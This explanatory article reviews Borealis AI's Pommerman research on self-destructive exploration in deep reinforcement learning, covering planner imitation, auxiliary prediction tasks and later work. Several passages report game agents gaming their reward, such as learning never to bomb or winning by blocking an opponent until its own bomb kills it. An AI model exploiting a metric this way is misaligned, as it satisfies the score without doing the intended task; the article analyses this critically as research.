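# Matthew E. Taylor's Borealis AI research on Pommerman and safer deep reinforcement learning

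## Why did the Borealis group study Pommerman, and why do learning agents kill themselves in it?

In 2018 and 2019, four researchers at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's artificial intelligence lab, published a series of papers about programs that learn to play Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs. The programs, or agents, learned by deep reinforcement learning. A neural network chose the moves, and training adjusted the network according to how each game ended. Such an agent tends to kill itself repeatedly with its own bombs before it learns much else. The group called these deaths suicides and treated them as a small, repeatable example of a general problem: a system that learns by trial and error will sometimes try things it cannot undo. They tested several remedies: imitation of a planning program, extra prediction tasks, and rules that remove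 deadly moves.

### The group

Most of the papers list Bilal Kartal and Pablo Hernandez-Leal as joint first authors with equal contributions. Chao Gao, a part-time intern, led the paper on how dangerous the game is for a beginner. Matthew E. Taylor is the last author.

Taylor came to Borealis AI from Washington State University, where he held a professorship in artificial intelligence and directed a robot learning laboratory. BetaKit's *RBC’s Borealis AI institute snags Washington State University professor* reported that he would help lead and expand the Edmonton office. The Org's career profile, *Matthew Taylor*, dates the job from October 2017 to March 2020, and Taylor's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, also give its length as two and a half years. Sources differ on his title. BetaKit gave it as senior researcher, RBC Borealis's post about a Pommerman competition as research director,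 and Amii's *Matthew (Matt) E. Taylor* as principal researcher. He is now a professor at the University of Alberta.

### Reinforcement learning and A3C

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each time step, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It picks actions using its policy, which here is a neural network that assigns a probability to every action. Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for slightly less than near ones. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps to its current policy. An episode is one complete game, from the starting board to a death or the step limit.

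The agent has no examples of the right moves to learn from, so it has to find them by exploration, trying actions whose results it does not yet know. At the start of training, it acts more or less at random. The methods here are also model-free, meaning the agent learns only from what happens when it acts and never uses the rules of the game to work out what a move will do.

The group built mostly on Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic, or A3C, an algorithm that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed at Google DeepMind. Its network has two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of the value of the current state. Many workers, each a separate process with its own copy of the game, play at the same time. After a fixed number of moves, or at the end of an episode, a worker compares what it got with what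 the critic had predicted:

$$A = R_n + \gamma^n\,V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

Here $R_n$ is the discounted reward over the last $n$ steps, $V_{\text{after}}$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, scaled down by the discount factor $\gamma$ once for each step, and $V_{\text{before}}$ is its estimate from before those steps. Training makes the action more likely if the result, the advantage $A$, is positive and less likely if it is negative. The worker sends its proposed changes to one shared network and receives an updated copy back. Because the workers are at different points in different games, their updates are less alike than successive updates from a single player would be, and Mnih and colleagues relied on that variety to keep learning stable. The Borealis group ran 24 workers in Pommerman.

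Training minimises a single number, the loss, which in the group's version of A3C has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{A3C} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_v + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_\pi - 0.01\,H(\pi)$$

The value loss $\mathcal{L}_v$ measures the critic's errors, and minimizing the policy loss $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. Subtracting it from the loss slightly rewards an even spread, which discourages the network from settling too early on a poor policy. This also keeps the agent trying random moves, some of which are deadly in Pommerman.

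A3C has little to learn from when rewards are rare. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, addressed this by also training the network on auxiliary tasks, whose answers the agent can check against its own experience. Their agent, UNREAL, learned among other things to predict whether the next frame would bring a reward, and to act to change the pixels in different parts of the screen. These tasks share the network's inner layers with the policy, so the policy can also use the features the network develops for them. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, UNREAL reached 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for A3C, and learned about ten times faster on average.

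In its simplest form the idea adds one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{A3C} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the extra task counts. The Borealis group borrowed this term and left out UNREAL's replay buffer, a store of past experience that UNREAL samples again and again. One reason, according to Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was to isolate the gain from the auxiliary task itself.

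### The game

Pommerman is a research version of the console game Bomberman. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues proposed it in *Pommerman* (2018) as a benchmark for multi-agent learning, a field that had relied heavily on two-player games such as Go and chess. They gave agents a symbolic description of the board instead of raw pixels so that training would need less computing power.

In the full game, four agents start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board and play either in two teams of two or each for itself. At each step, all the agents act simultaneously, and each can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or lay a bomb. Each cell is an open passage, a rigid wall or wood. Wood blocks the routes between the agents at the start, so an agent must bomb through it to reach the others.

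Each agent starts with one bomb, which explodes ten steps after the agent lays it. The agent then gets the bomb back. Flames spread along the bomb's row and column and last two steps. They burn wood, set off other bombs and kill any agent they touch, including the one that laid the bomb. Half of the wooden cells hide a power-up that gives an agent an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs across the board. An episode lasts up to 800 steps, and agents get a reward only at the end, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If the last two players die on the same step, both get −1.

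For most of their experiments, the Borealis researchers reduced the game to Mini Pommerman, with two players on an 8 by 8 board. The walls, wood, power-ups and starting corners still change with every episode. The learner faced either a Static opponent, which never moves or lays a bomb, or SimpleAgent, the rule-based player supplied with the simulator. SimpleAgent collects power-ups, lays bombs when an enemy is near and is fairly good at dodging blasts.

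Resnick and colleagues, who designed Pommerman, reported that two popular algorithms, Deep Q-Learning and Proximal Policy Optimization, failed against SimpleAgent unless they used very large batches of experience and extra rewards for intermediate achievements. In the first Borealis paper, *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2018), Deep Q-Learning and a variant with memory also failed, learning only "coward" strategies in which the agent never lays a bomb.

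### How often a random agent blows itself up

Resnick and colleagues had already pointed out that laying a bomb is strongly correlated with losing, although no agent can win without doing it well. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) quantified the danger in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose an agent has just laid its only bomb and acts at random until the bomb goes off. At each step it can only move in one of four directions or stay put, so after $t$ steps there are $5^t$ equally likely sequences of actions. The chance that it is then on a particular cell is the number of sequences that end there, divided by $5^t$.

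On an empty grid that number is easy to build up step by step. To be on cell $p$ at time $t$, the agent must have been on $p$ or on one of its four neighbours at time $t-1$. Hence

$$N(p,t) = N(p,t-1) + \sum_{q} N(q,t-1)$$

where $q$ runs over the neighbours. The count starts with a single 1 on the agent's own cell. One step later that cell and its four neighbours each hold a 1. After two steps the starting cell holds 5, its neighbours 2 each, the four diagonal cells 2 each, and the four cells two steps away in a straight line 1 each, which makes 25.

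Obstacles change the count because a move into a wall, into wood or off the board leaves the agent where it was. A random walker in a cramped corner therefore tends to stay there. The agent begins on top of the bomb and cannot return to that cell after stepping off, so to remain on the bomb it must stay put or bump into something at every step. If obstacles fill $b$ of the four neighbouring cells, $(b+1)^t$ sequences do this. With two sides blocked and nine steps left, that is $3^9$, or 19,683 out of 1,953,125 sequences, about 1%. So the agent almost always gets off the bomb but doesn't get far enough away.

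The risk of suicide is the sum of the probabilities that a randomly moving agent is on each of the cells in flames. On a randomly drawn starting board, Gao and colleagues found risks of 0.39, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.38 for the four corners. The agent is caught about 40% of the time even though the flames reach only the bomb's cell and the cells right beside it. The risk falls to 0.16 in the most favourable position, the centre of a board with no obstacles, which never occurs in real games.

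Winning a game takes more than one bomb. If each bomb carries a risk $x$ of killing the agent, the chance of surviving $k$ of them is $(1-x)^k$. Gao and colleagues say it is not uncommon for an agent to need eight bombs to clear a path to the enemy. At a risk of 0.4, the chance of surviving all eight is $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. Even at the ideal 0.16, it is only about 25%. An agent that survives still gets no reward until its opponents are dead.

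Their worst case is a corridor with wood on both sides. The agent lays a long-range bomb at the closed end, and the only refuge is around a corner at the far end, nine moves away. Exactly one of the $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ possible sequences leads to safety, so a random agent would need about two million attempts on average to escape once. Each further step of corridor multiplies that number by five. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019), which presents the same examples, adds that looking one step ahead would not save the agent, because the number of sequences would still be exponential. The corridor is an extreme case, though, because its bomb has a strength of ten. An agent starts at two and gains one with each range power-up, so it would first have to collect eight.

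The calculation makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the agent moves uniformly at random and everything else on the board stands still. The figure of 0.4 therefore describes a beginner, since a partly trained network no longer moves at random. The calculation understates some dangers of the real game, because enemies also lay bombs and flames burn for two steps, while it includes only the agent's position when the bomb explodes. Raising 0.6 to the eighth power overstates the danger, at least in part, because it treats every bomb as if it went off on a fresh board, when each explosion may clear wood and leave more room to run. Both papers also do the calculation only for the 11 by 11 board, and the risk may well be different on the Mini Pommerman board, where most of the training took place. The main point still holds, because it depends only on each bomb carrying a substantial risk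 and the game requiring many bombs.

### Rewards that mislead

Suicide cuts episodes short and corrupts the reward signal from which the agent learns. Kartal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of misleading episode in the two-player game. In a false negative, the agent receives −1 because it blew itself up, with no enemy bomb involved. In a false positive, the agent receives +1 because the opponent blew itself up, without any skill on the agent's part. The papers describe such rewards as deceptive.

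False negatives teach the agent not to lay bombs. The agent lays a bomb a few steps before every suicide, and training lowers the probability of actions that precede a bad result. Bombing helps only if the agent then runs away, and it cannot practise running away from its bombs unless it lays some. A small shift from never bombing towards bombing causes more deaths and hardly any wins, so training pushes the policy back. Never bombing is a local optimum, meaning that every small change makes the policy worse, even though a very different policy would do far better.

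Discounting also favours passivity, even when a tie is penalised as heavily as a death. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) reports a reward of −1 for either outcome in Mini Pommerman. The group's A3C experiments used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so at the first move, a −1 received at step 800 counts as roughly −0.45, while a −1 from a bomb that explodes around step ten counts as −0.99. Doing nothing for 800 steps therefore scores better than an early suicide.

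False positives then reward the agent for being passive. SimpleAgent sometimes kills itself with its own bombs, especially after picking up several extra ones, and the learning agent gets the +1 just for staying out of the way. Static opponents never kill themselves, so the agent encounters only false negatives against them, which makes them a cleaner test of whether it can learn to use a bomb.

RBC Borealis describes an agent that took this further. It waited until SimpleAgent had laid a bomb and started to walk away, then stepped towards the same cell at the same moment, which under the simulator's rules sent both players back to where they had been. The agent repeated this until the bomb killed SimpleAgent, so it won without laying a bomb itself. The policy was excellent against SimpleAgent, but agents trained this way had stopped placing bombs and were easy targets for any other opponent.

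### Safe exploration

These agents lack what the group calls safe exploration. It takes the definition from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of simple test environments from DeepMind. An agent explores safely if it respects safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. A robot that knocks people over during training fails this test, even if it stops once training is complete. In Pommerman the constraint is narrow. The catastrophic event is the agent killing itself with its own bomb, and the harm stays inside the simulator.

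When an agent kills itself in Pommerman, the episode ends and the agent loses, so avoiding catastrophe is nearly the same goal as learning from fewer episodes, which researchers call sample efficiency. The April 2019 version of the planner work has "Safer" in its title and opens with catastrophic events, while the July version, *Action Guidance*, presents much the same method as a way to improve sample efficiency. In a setting where the dangerous action earned a high reward, the two goals would differ, and a method that served one might not help with the other.

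Kartal and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning roughly into methods that change what the agent tries to maximise, for instance by penalising risk, and methods that change how it explores. Their own work is of the second kind. One earlier method of this kind has a human block catastrophic actions. The researchers who tried it had some success on Atari games but argued that it would take too much human labour in more complex environments. The Borealis group looked for automatic substitutes. They first gave the network a planner to imitate, in a method named PI-A3C, and then used rules that remove deadly moves before the network chooses.

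## Can imitating a weak planner make exploration safer?

The group's first remedy was to have the network imitate a cautious planner. Before each move, a planner tries out possible continuations in a copy of the game rather than learning from experience, so it can find out that a bomb is deadly without dying in the real game. Kartal and colleagues' planner did fairly well against SimpleAgent when it played Pommerman by itself, but it took far longer than the 100 milliseconds per move that the competition rules allow. A trained network picks a move almost at once, so their method, Planner Imitation A3C (PI-A3C), uses the planner only as a teacher during training.

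### Monte Carlo tree search

The planner is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree whose root is the current board. Each node is a complete state of the game, and each link is an action that leads from one state to the next. The search grows the tree by one node at a time, repeating four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows the most promising links until it reaches a state with an action it has not yet tried.
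2. Expansion: it adds the state that this action leads to as a new node.
3. Rollout: from the new node, it plays on with random moves for every player. The Borealis planner cut these rollouts short to save time.
4. Back-propagation: it passes the result back up to the root, updating the visit count and average score of every node on the way.

During selection, the search has to weigh moves that have scored well against moves it has hardly tried. It takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound, or UCB:

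$$UCB(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score so far of action $a$ in state $s$, $n(s)$ is the number of visits to that state, and $n(s')$ is the number of visits to the state that $a$ leads to. The group set $C$ to the usual $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose the search has visited a state 75 times. A move with an average score of 0.3 after 40 visits gets 0.3 + 0.46 = 0.76, while one with an average of 0 after 10 visits gets 0.93, so the search looks at the second move again. When the budget runs out, the planner plays the move it has visited most often.

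The Borealis planner was weak because it used only 75 or 150 rollouts per move. An earlier method for training a network to copy MCTS had used 10,000, which Kartal and colleagues say would take hours in Pommerman's slow simulator. With six possible actions, there are 216 sequences of three moves, so 75 rollouts cannot cover even the next three moves, and a bomb takes ten steps to explode. The planner's information about the explosion must therefore come largely from the random rollouts. These end badly more often when the agent is still close to the bomb, which is usually enough for the planner to choose to move away.

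### How PI-A3C works

PI-A3C turns $k$ of A3C's 24 workers into demonstrators. At each step of a demonstrator's game, MCTS picks the move. The worker also shows the same observation to its own copy of the network and records the probability that the network would have given to each action. It then computes an imitation loss over the $N$ moves of the episode:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PI} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^i \log \hat{a}^i$$

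Here $a^i$ is a list with a 1 for the planner's move and a 0 for each of the other five, and $\hat{a}^i$ is the network's list of probabilities. The zeros remove every term except the one for the planner's move, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that move. The loss is 1.79 if the network spreads its probability evenly over the six actions, and 0.11 if it gives the planner's move 90%.

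The demonstrator adds this to its usual A3C loss as an auxiliary task. The extra term has a weight of 1 for demonstrators, a value the group did not tune, and 0 for ordinary workers. The planner affects ordinary workers only through the shared network, which the demonstrators help to update.

Kartal and colleagues call the method on-policy, meaning it doesn't store old experience and uses each planner move once. The term fits the demonstrators only loosely, because their moves come from the planner, not the policy being trained.

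Other researchers had already combined search with learning. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Tree search finds good moves, a network learns to generalise from them, and the network then guides the next search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used the same idea in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level. Its search ran 1,600 simulations per move and used the network's evaluation of a position instead of random rollouts.

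The Borealis papers describe these systems as sequential, with search producing data before the network trains on it, whereas PI-A3C does both at once. This slightly overstates the difference, since AlphaGo Zero's network trained in parallel with the games. Other differences matter more. In AlphaGo Zero, search picks every move and the policy learns only from search, whereas most PI-A3C workers act without search and learn from reward. AlphaGo Zero's network also learns how the search divided its visits among all the moves, while PI-A3C's learns only which move the planner chose. AlphaGo Zero's search gets stronger as the network improves, but the standard PI-A3C planner stays equally weak throughout training, so the learner can surpass it only by learning from reward.

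### What the experiments found

The group trained every method on Mini Pommerman with 24 processor cores, for 12 hours against a Static opponent and for three days against SimpleAgent. It ran each setting with three random seeds. The learning curves for PI-A3C exclude the demonstrators' games, so they measure only the network's own play. Each method got the same machine time, so the comparison accounts for PI-A3C's slow planning.

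PI-A3C learned faster than A3C against both opponents and came to outperform the planner it imitated. Kartal and colleagues report that against SimpleAgent, A3C had a mean reward of −0.27 and the 75-rollout planner alone had −0.23, while PI-A3C did better than either. Against the Static opponent, the planner alone did worse than both learners, mostly because it failed to kill an enemy that never moved.

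More surprisingly, the planner with 75 rollouts was a better demonstrator than the one with 150. Kartal and colleagues suggest that speed matters more than quality. A planner that runs half as many rollouts makes about twice as many moves in the same time, so it sends more updates to the shared network early on. With a single demonstrator, the other 23 workers are ordinary, and the sooner they stop killing themselves with their own bombs, the sooner they can learn something useful.

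The experiment with several demonstrators fits this explanation. Against SimpleAgent, three demonstrators using 150 rollouts did better than one using 150 and about as well as one using 75. Six did no better than three. Either three already gave the network enough examples, or the extra examples only made up for having fewer ordinary workers.

A simpler possibility, which the papers do not discuss, is that the slower planner was hardly any better. Every game that is not a win scores −1, so the mean rewards can be converted into wins. With twice the rollouts, the planner won 92 of 200 games instead of 88 against the Static opponent, and 80 instead of about 77 against SimpleAgent. Differences that small could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a much stronger but slower teacher would be worth the extra time.

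The advantage of the faster planner may also be temporary. In the December 2018 workshop paper, which used one demonstrator against SimpleAgent, Kartal and colleagues found that the 75-rollout version learned faster but the 150-rollout version ended level or slightly ahead. The 2019 papers report that the extra rollouts brought no gain and can even hurt. With three runs per setting, it is hard to tell which account is right.

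In a last variant, the planner chose its rollout moves with the network being trained instead of at random. This brings PI-A3C closer to Expert Iteration, because the planner now improves as the network does. Learning was faster on average but varied more from run to run.

### Did the agents explore more safely?

The only direct evidence for "safer" is a statement in both the December 2018 paper and Kartal and colleagues' April 2019 version that imitating MCTS led to fewer training episodes with suicides. Neither gives the number of such episodes for PI-A3C or A3C, and all their learning curves show reward. The July 2019 conference version, which leads with sample efficiency, omits the statement but still describes the exploration as safer.

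Reward is a poor substitute for a count of suicides because Pommerman scores a tie as −1, the same as a death. Kartal and colleagues report that the planner, with 75 rollouts against the Static opponent, won 88 of 200 games, killed itself in 4 and tied 108, for a mean reward of −0.12. An agent that won 88 games and blew itself up in the other 112 would have the same mean. The planner died by its own bomb in only 2% of games, whereas a randomly moving agent runs a risk of roughly 40% with each bomb on the full-size board. Some of that safety may come from laying few bombs, but Kartal and colleagues do not report how many the planner laid.

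The mean reward $r$ gives an upper bound on the share of games that ended in suicide. The agent failed to win $(1-r)/2$ of its games, and suicides cannot exceed that share. At a mean reward of 0.8, suicides account for at most 10% of games, but at −0.8 they could account for anywhere from 0 to 90%. The bound is therefore useful late in training but nearly useless at the start, which is the period safe exploration is mainly concerned with.

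The curves against the Static opponent are a little more informative than those against SimpleAgent, where the agent may win just by being passive. To beat the Static opponent, the agent must lay a bomb and get away, so a rising curve is evidence that it is learning to survive its own bombs.

Later work on Pommerman shows that this is a practical problem. In *Know your Enemy*, Weil, Czech and colleagues (2023) combined tree search with a learned network in the four-player game. They trained the network on games between rule-based agents, then improved it with reinforcement learning. In one configuration, the win rate rose from about 80% to 90% while the agent increasingly stood still and waited for its opponents to make mistakes. Weil and colleagues noticed this because they also recorded the agents' actions and positions on the board, and they concluded that win rate alone is not enough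 to judge an agent in this game.

PI-A3C also puts no constraint on the ordinary workers. With one demonstrator, 23 of the 24 workers start with the same nearly random moves as in plain A3C, and their moves become safer only as the shared network changes. If safe exploration means respecting the constraint from the start of learning, PI-A3C does not provide it and at best shortens the dangerous period.

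This approach is also limited by the planner's need for a simulator, where it repeatedly tries moves to find out which are deadly. The planner cannot run without one, but if an accurate simulator exists, the learner could do its dangerous early training there too, and its deaths would do no harm. The December 2018 paper suggests that the agent could learn a model of the world and plan in that, but the model would still need a source of information about deadly situations.

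Kartal and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that a Pommerman agent has to survive its own bombs before it can learn anything else. The planner can help without knowing how to win, as long as it avoids moves that lead to an early death. Once the network has copied that habit, the agent lives long enough to learn the rest from reward. On this view, a planner with 4 suicides and 108 ties is a good teacher, and an agent that learns to win sooner must also have stopped killing itself sooner.

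This explanation of why a weak planner helps is convincing, and the results against the Static opponent support it. It makes a fall in suicides likely, but it doesn't show how large the fall was or how many times the agents died before it. The group counted the planner's suicides, so it could evidently have counted the learners' too, which would have answered both questions.

The papers also propose an approach closer to real protection, in which the network would normally play by itself and hand over to the planner only in dangerous moments, such as when a bomb is about to explode. One possible trigger was the network's own prediction of how close the episode was to ending. The papers report no test of this approach.

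### Later work with planners as guides

Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search*, name the Borealis method as the closest earlier work to theirs. They used MCTS as a guide in every state, rather than giving a planner to a few workers, and their network learned from the planner's value estimates as well as its moves. On 21 Atari games, with the same setting for all, the guided agent beat the unguided one on 12, matched it on 4 and did worse on 5. Guidance increased training time from 4 hours to 18. Calling the planner at every second step cut this to 11 hours with nearly the same performance, which again suggests that a learner doesn't need all the guidance available. The planner had a considerable advantage, however, because it searched inside a model of each game that had already been trained for 50 million steps, while the agents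 themselves trained for 100,000.

By 2025 researchers were also using tree search to train language models on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) argues, much as the Borealis papers do, that a model that only samples its own answers keeps returning to familiar lines of reasoning and rarely reaches deeper ones. Unlike the Borealis work, though, DeepSearch has no reason to avoid failures during training, because a wrong answer harms nobody. When the search finds no correct solution, it picks a confident wrong one for the model to learn from.

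Much of the recent work examines how imitation can limit a learner, which may stay mediocre if it keeps copying a mediocre teacher. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) warns that cloning a planner can hold the policy close to what the planner already does. Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, dropped the imitation loss. They used demonstrations only to decide which actions the agent should try, by adding noise to its policy, and reported up to two to three times better results than earlier methods on seven simulated control tasks. In *GEM-MPC* (2026), the policy copies a stored plan only if the current value estimates suggest that doing so will not make the policy worse. PI-A3C has no such safeguard, and its imitation weight stays at 1 throughout training.

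Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use results during training to decide when to withdraw the expert. The expert, which can be a planner, and the learner take turns controlling the agent for blocks of 100 steps. The expert's share of the blocks grows while its blocks earn clearly more reward than the learner's and shrinks once they don't. The learner imitates the expert only on the expert's blocks and learns from reward only on its own, which avoids PI-A3C's ambiguity about whose actions the demonstrators are learning from. A small penalty for using the expert eventually reduces its share to zero. Without that penalty, the expert's share never reached zero on 13 of 25 control tasks, and the learner got no better than the expert.

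Across 34 tasks, this method learned faster overall than existing methods, with or without a guide. A further test is quite similar to Pommerman. The agent has to cross a slippery frozen lake where a third of the cells are holes that end the episode, and it gets a reward only for reaching the far side. The planner doesn't account for slipping, stays too close to the holes and never gets across. An agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization and no guide never leaves the start, much like the Pommerman agents that never lay a bomb. The agent guided by the planner crosses in 98.5% of episodes, compared with 28% for the next best method.

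That is stronger evidence than the Borealis group had that an agent can learn well from a poor planner, but it is evidence about the finished policy. Affinita and colleagues measure return and speed of learning. They don't report how often the agent fell into a hole during training, when a planner that never made it across was partly guiding it.

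## Does predicting the end of the game, or the opponent's next move, help an agent learn?

Planner imitation needs a simulator and a slow search. The group also tried auxiliary tasks, which take much less computation. In these tasks, the network predicts things the agent finds out anyway as it plays. In terminal prediction, the network estimates how near the game is to its end. In agent modeling, it predicts the other player's next action. Neither task stops the agent from making a deadly move, so they can make training safer only by helping the agent learn sooner.

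### Terminal prediction

Since Pommerman gives a reward only at the end of a game, Kartal and colleagues wanted a training signal for every move. At step $i$ of a game, the network outputs an estimate $y_i^p$ of how far the game has progressed, and the loss compares it with a target:

$$y_i = \frac{i}{N}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\left(y_i - y_i^p\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the length of a game, so the target rises in a straight line from 0 at the start to 1 at step $N$. The full method, A3C-TP, adds half of this loss to the usual one:

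$$\mathcal{L}_{A3C\text{-}TP} = \mathcal{L}_{A3C} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{TP}$$

The group chose the weight of 0.5 after trying four values on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. A weight of 1 made learning worse, apparently because too much of the network's training went toward the prediction, and 0.25 gave less consistent results.

The choice of $N$ matters a great deal. In the December 2018 paper, Kartal and colleagues set $N$ to the length of the current game, which is available only when the game ends. The 2019 version replaced it with the average length of the last 100 games, so a worker can compute the target at every step and no longer has to keep a whole game's calculations in memory until the end.

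Suppose the last 100 games took 200 steps on average. The two versions then give these targets:

| Game | 2018 target, ten steps before the end | 2018 target at the end | 2019 target, ten steps before the end | 2019 target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent dies at step 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Game ends at step 200 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Game ends at step 300 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.50 |

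In a game that runs longer than average, the 2019 target exceeds 1, although Kartal and colleagues describe the targets as lying between 0 and 1 and do not mention a cap.

Replacing the current game's length with a running average changes the task more than the paper suggests. The target then depends only on how many steps have passed, not on when the game ends, so a game that is about to end gets the same target as one that will go on for another 500 steps. The network's input has no step counter, so it has to estimate the stage of the game from the board, for instance from how much wood is left. That may well be useful to learn, but it isn't a prediction of the end. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the task as anticipating whether a state will lead to the end of an episode, which fits the 2018 target better than the 2019 one.

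### What terminal prediction achieved

Kartal and colleagues compared A3C-TP with plain A3C, using three random seeds for each. In Mini Pommerman, A3C-TP learned faster against both opponents. Plain A3C needed almost a million episodes to converge against the Static opponent. Against SimpleAgent, A3C-TP also reached a higher reward.

Outside Pommerman, A3C-TP did better on the Atari games Q\*bert and CrazyClimber and on BipedalWalker, in which the agent learns to control a simulated two-legged walker. There was no clear difference on BeamRider and SpaceInvaders. Kartal and colleagues concluded that the prediction task does not seem to hurt and sometimes helps. A stronger claim would be hard to support with three runs per setting and no statistical tests.

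In the 2019 paper, Kartal and colleagues explain the change to a running average by writing that the original target "did not provide significant improvement", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. The December 2018 paper describes exactly that target and reports that A3C-TP learned much faster than A3C and found better policies against both Pommerman opponents. The 2018 experiments also used a weight of 1, the value that did worst in the later Atari test. Kartal and colleagues don't say where the original target failed, so the remark may refer only to Atari, or the 2018 paper may describe its own method inaccurately. The later results are safer to rely on because they come with a stated number of runs and a tested weight.

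The uncertainty also affects the one experiment that combined terminal prediction with planner imitation. In 2018, Kartal and colleagues added an MCTS demonstrator to A3C-TP and trained against SimpleAgent for three days. With either 75 or 150 rollouts per move, the combination converged in fewer episodes than A3C-TP alone, and it gave the best results in the paper. This is reasonable evidence that the planner's demonstrations still helped a network that was already learning the extra task, but weaker evidence about terminal prediction as the group later defined it.

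### Using the prediction as a warning

Kartal and colleagues designed terminal prediction mainly to trigger the hand-over to the planner, which they proposed but left to future work. A prediction close to 1 would signal a possible suicide. The 2019 version adds the critic's value estimate, because a game can also end in a win. When the prediction is high, a high value means the agent is probably about to win and should carry on, while a low value means it is probably about to die and should explore other moves or ask a demonstrator for help.

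The idea is sensible, but the 2019 target doesn't suit it. In the example above, an agent that is one step from blowing itself up at step 20 has a target of 0.10, while an agent in no danger at step 190 has 0.95. A threshold on this prediction would trigger the planner late in long games and miss the early suicides, which the group most wanted to prevent. The 2018 target could work as a warning, but its value ten steps before the end varies with the length of the game, from 0.50 in a 20-step game to almost 0.99 in an 800-step game. Kartal and colleagues also point out that the network would need a warm-up period before its predictions were reliable, and the agent would die most often during that period.

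Predicting the number of steps left would avoid some of these problems. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) trains robot models to predict how many steps remain until they succeed at a task. In one example, a robot lets go of a peg too early, and the predicted range immediately widens to cover both quick and slow recoveries. A warning signal should respond to mistakes in this way, although this one measures the distance to success rather than to disaster.

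### Predicting the other player's next move

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the network predict the next move of another agent, either an opponent or a teammate. The learner sees the actual move one step later, so the correct answers don't have to be labeled separately.

They built two versions. AMS-A3C (agent modeling by parameter sharing) adds one output to the A3C network, which gives a probability for each of the other agent's possible actions. This prediction affects the agent's policy only indirectly, because both use the same inner layers and training adjusts those layers for both.

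In AMF-A3C (agent modeling by policy features), the network splits into two branches after the convolutional layers, which process the picture of the board. One branch produces a list of numbers, called features, that the network uses to predict the other agent's action. The other branch produces features for the agent's own policy and value. The network multiplies the two lists number by number, then computes the policy and value from the result. An opponent feature close to zero therefore nearly cancels the agent's matching feature, while a large one amplifies it. Each branch has 64 units per layer, compared with 128 in AMS-A3C, which keeps the number of weights the same.

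Both versions use the same loss. With one other agent it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{A3C} + \lambda_{AM}\,\mathcal{L}_{AM}$$

where $\lambda_{AM}$ is the weight of the extra task. The term $\mathcal{L}_{AM}$ has the same formula as the imitation loss in PI-A3C, with the other agent's action in place of the planner's. Here, though, the network does not copy the moves. It learns to expect them. With several other agents, the extra term averages over them.

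In the first test, a cooperative task, two agents on a grid had to stand on either side of an object, pick it up and carry it to a goal. The object moved only if both chose the same direction, and they got a reward only for delivering it. The learner's teammate was either "hesitant", moving at random but with a bias in the right direction, or "stubborn", preferring a fixed path once it held the object.

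Over ten runs, all the methods did about equally well for the first 30,000 episodes. After that, both agent-modeling versions earned more than A3C, whose reward fell with the hesitant teammate. AMS-A3C's advantage was statistically significant from episode 60,000 with the hesitant teammate and from 90,000 with the stubborn one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also observed that the agents reached the goal faster once they were holding the object, when knowing which way the teammate will go matters most.

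In Mini Pommerman, the researchers trained agents against SimpleAgent for 6 million episodes, with five runs per method. AMS-A3C and AMF-A3C both ended well ahead of A3C, but the difference became significant only at 3.5 million episodes for AMS-A3C and 5.5 million for AMF-A3C. There is no sign that predicting SimpleAgent's moves helped the agents get through the early, suicidal part of training any faster. The rewards are hard to compare with those in the group's other papers because the agents in this experiment received extra rewards during the game.

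### How the agents beat SimpleAgent

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues watched the trained agents play and saw them block SimpleAgent's moves until its own bomb killed it. Agents trained with plain A3C had not learned to do this.

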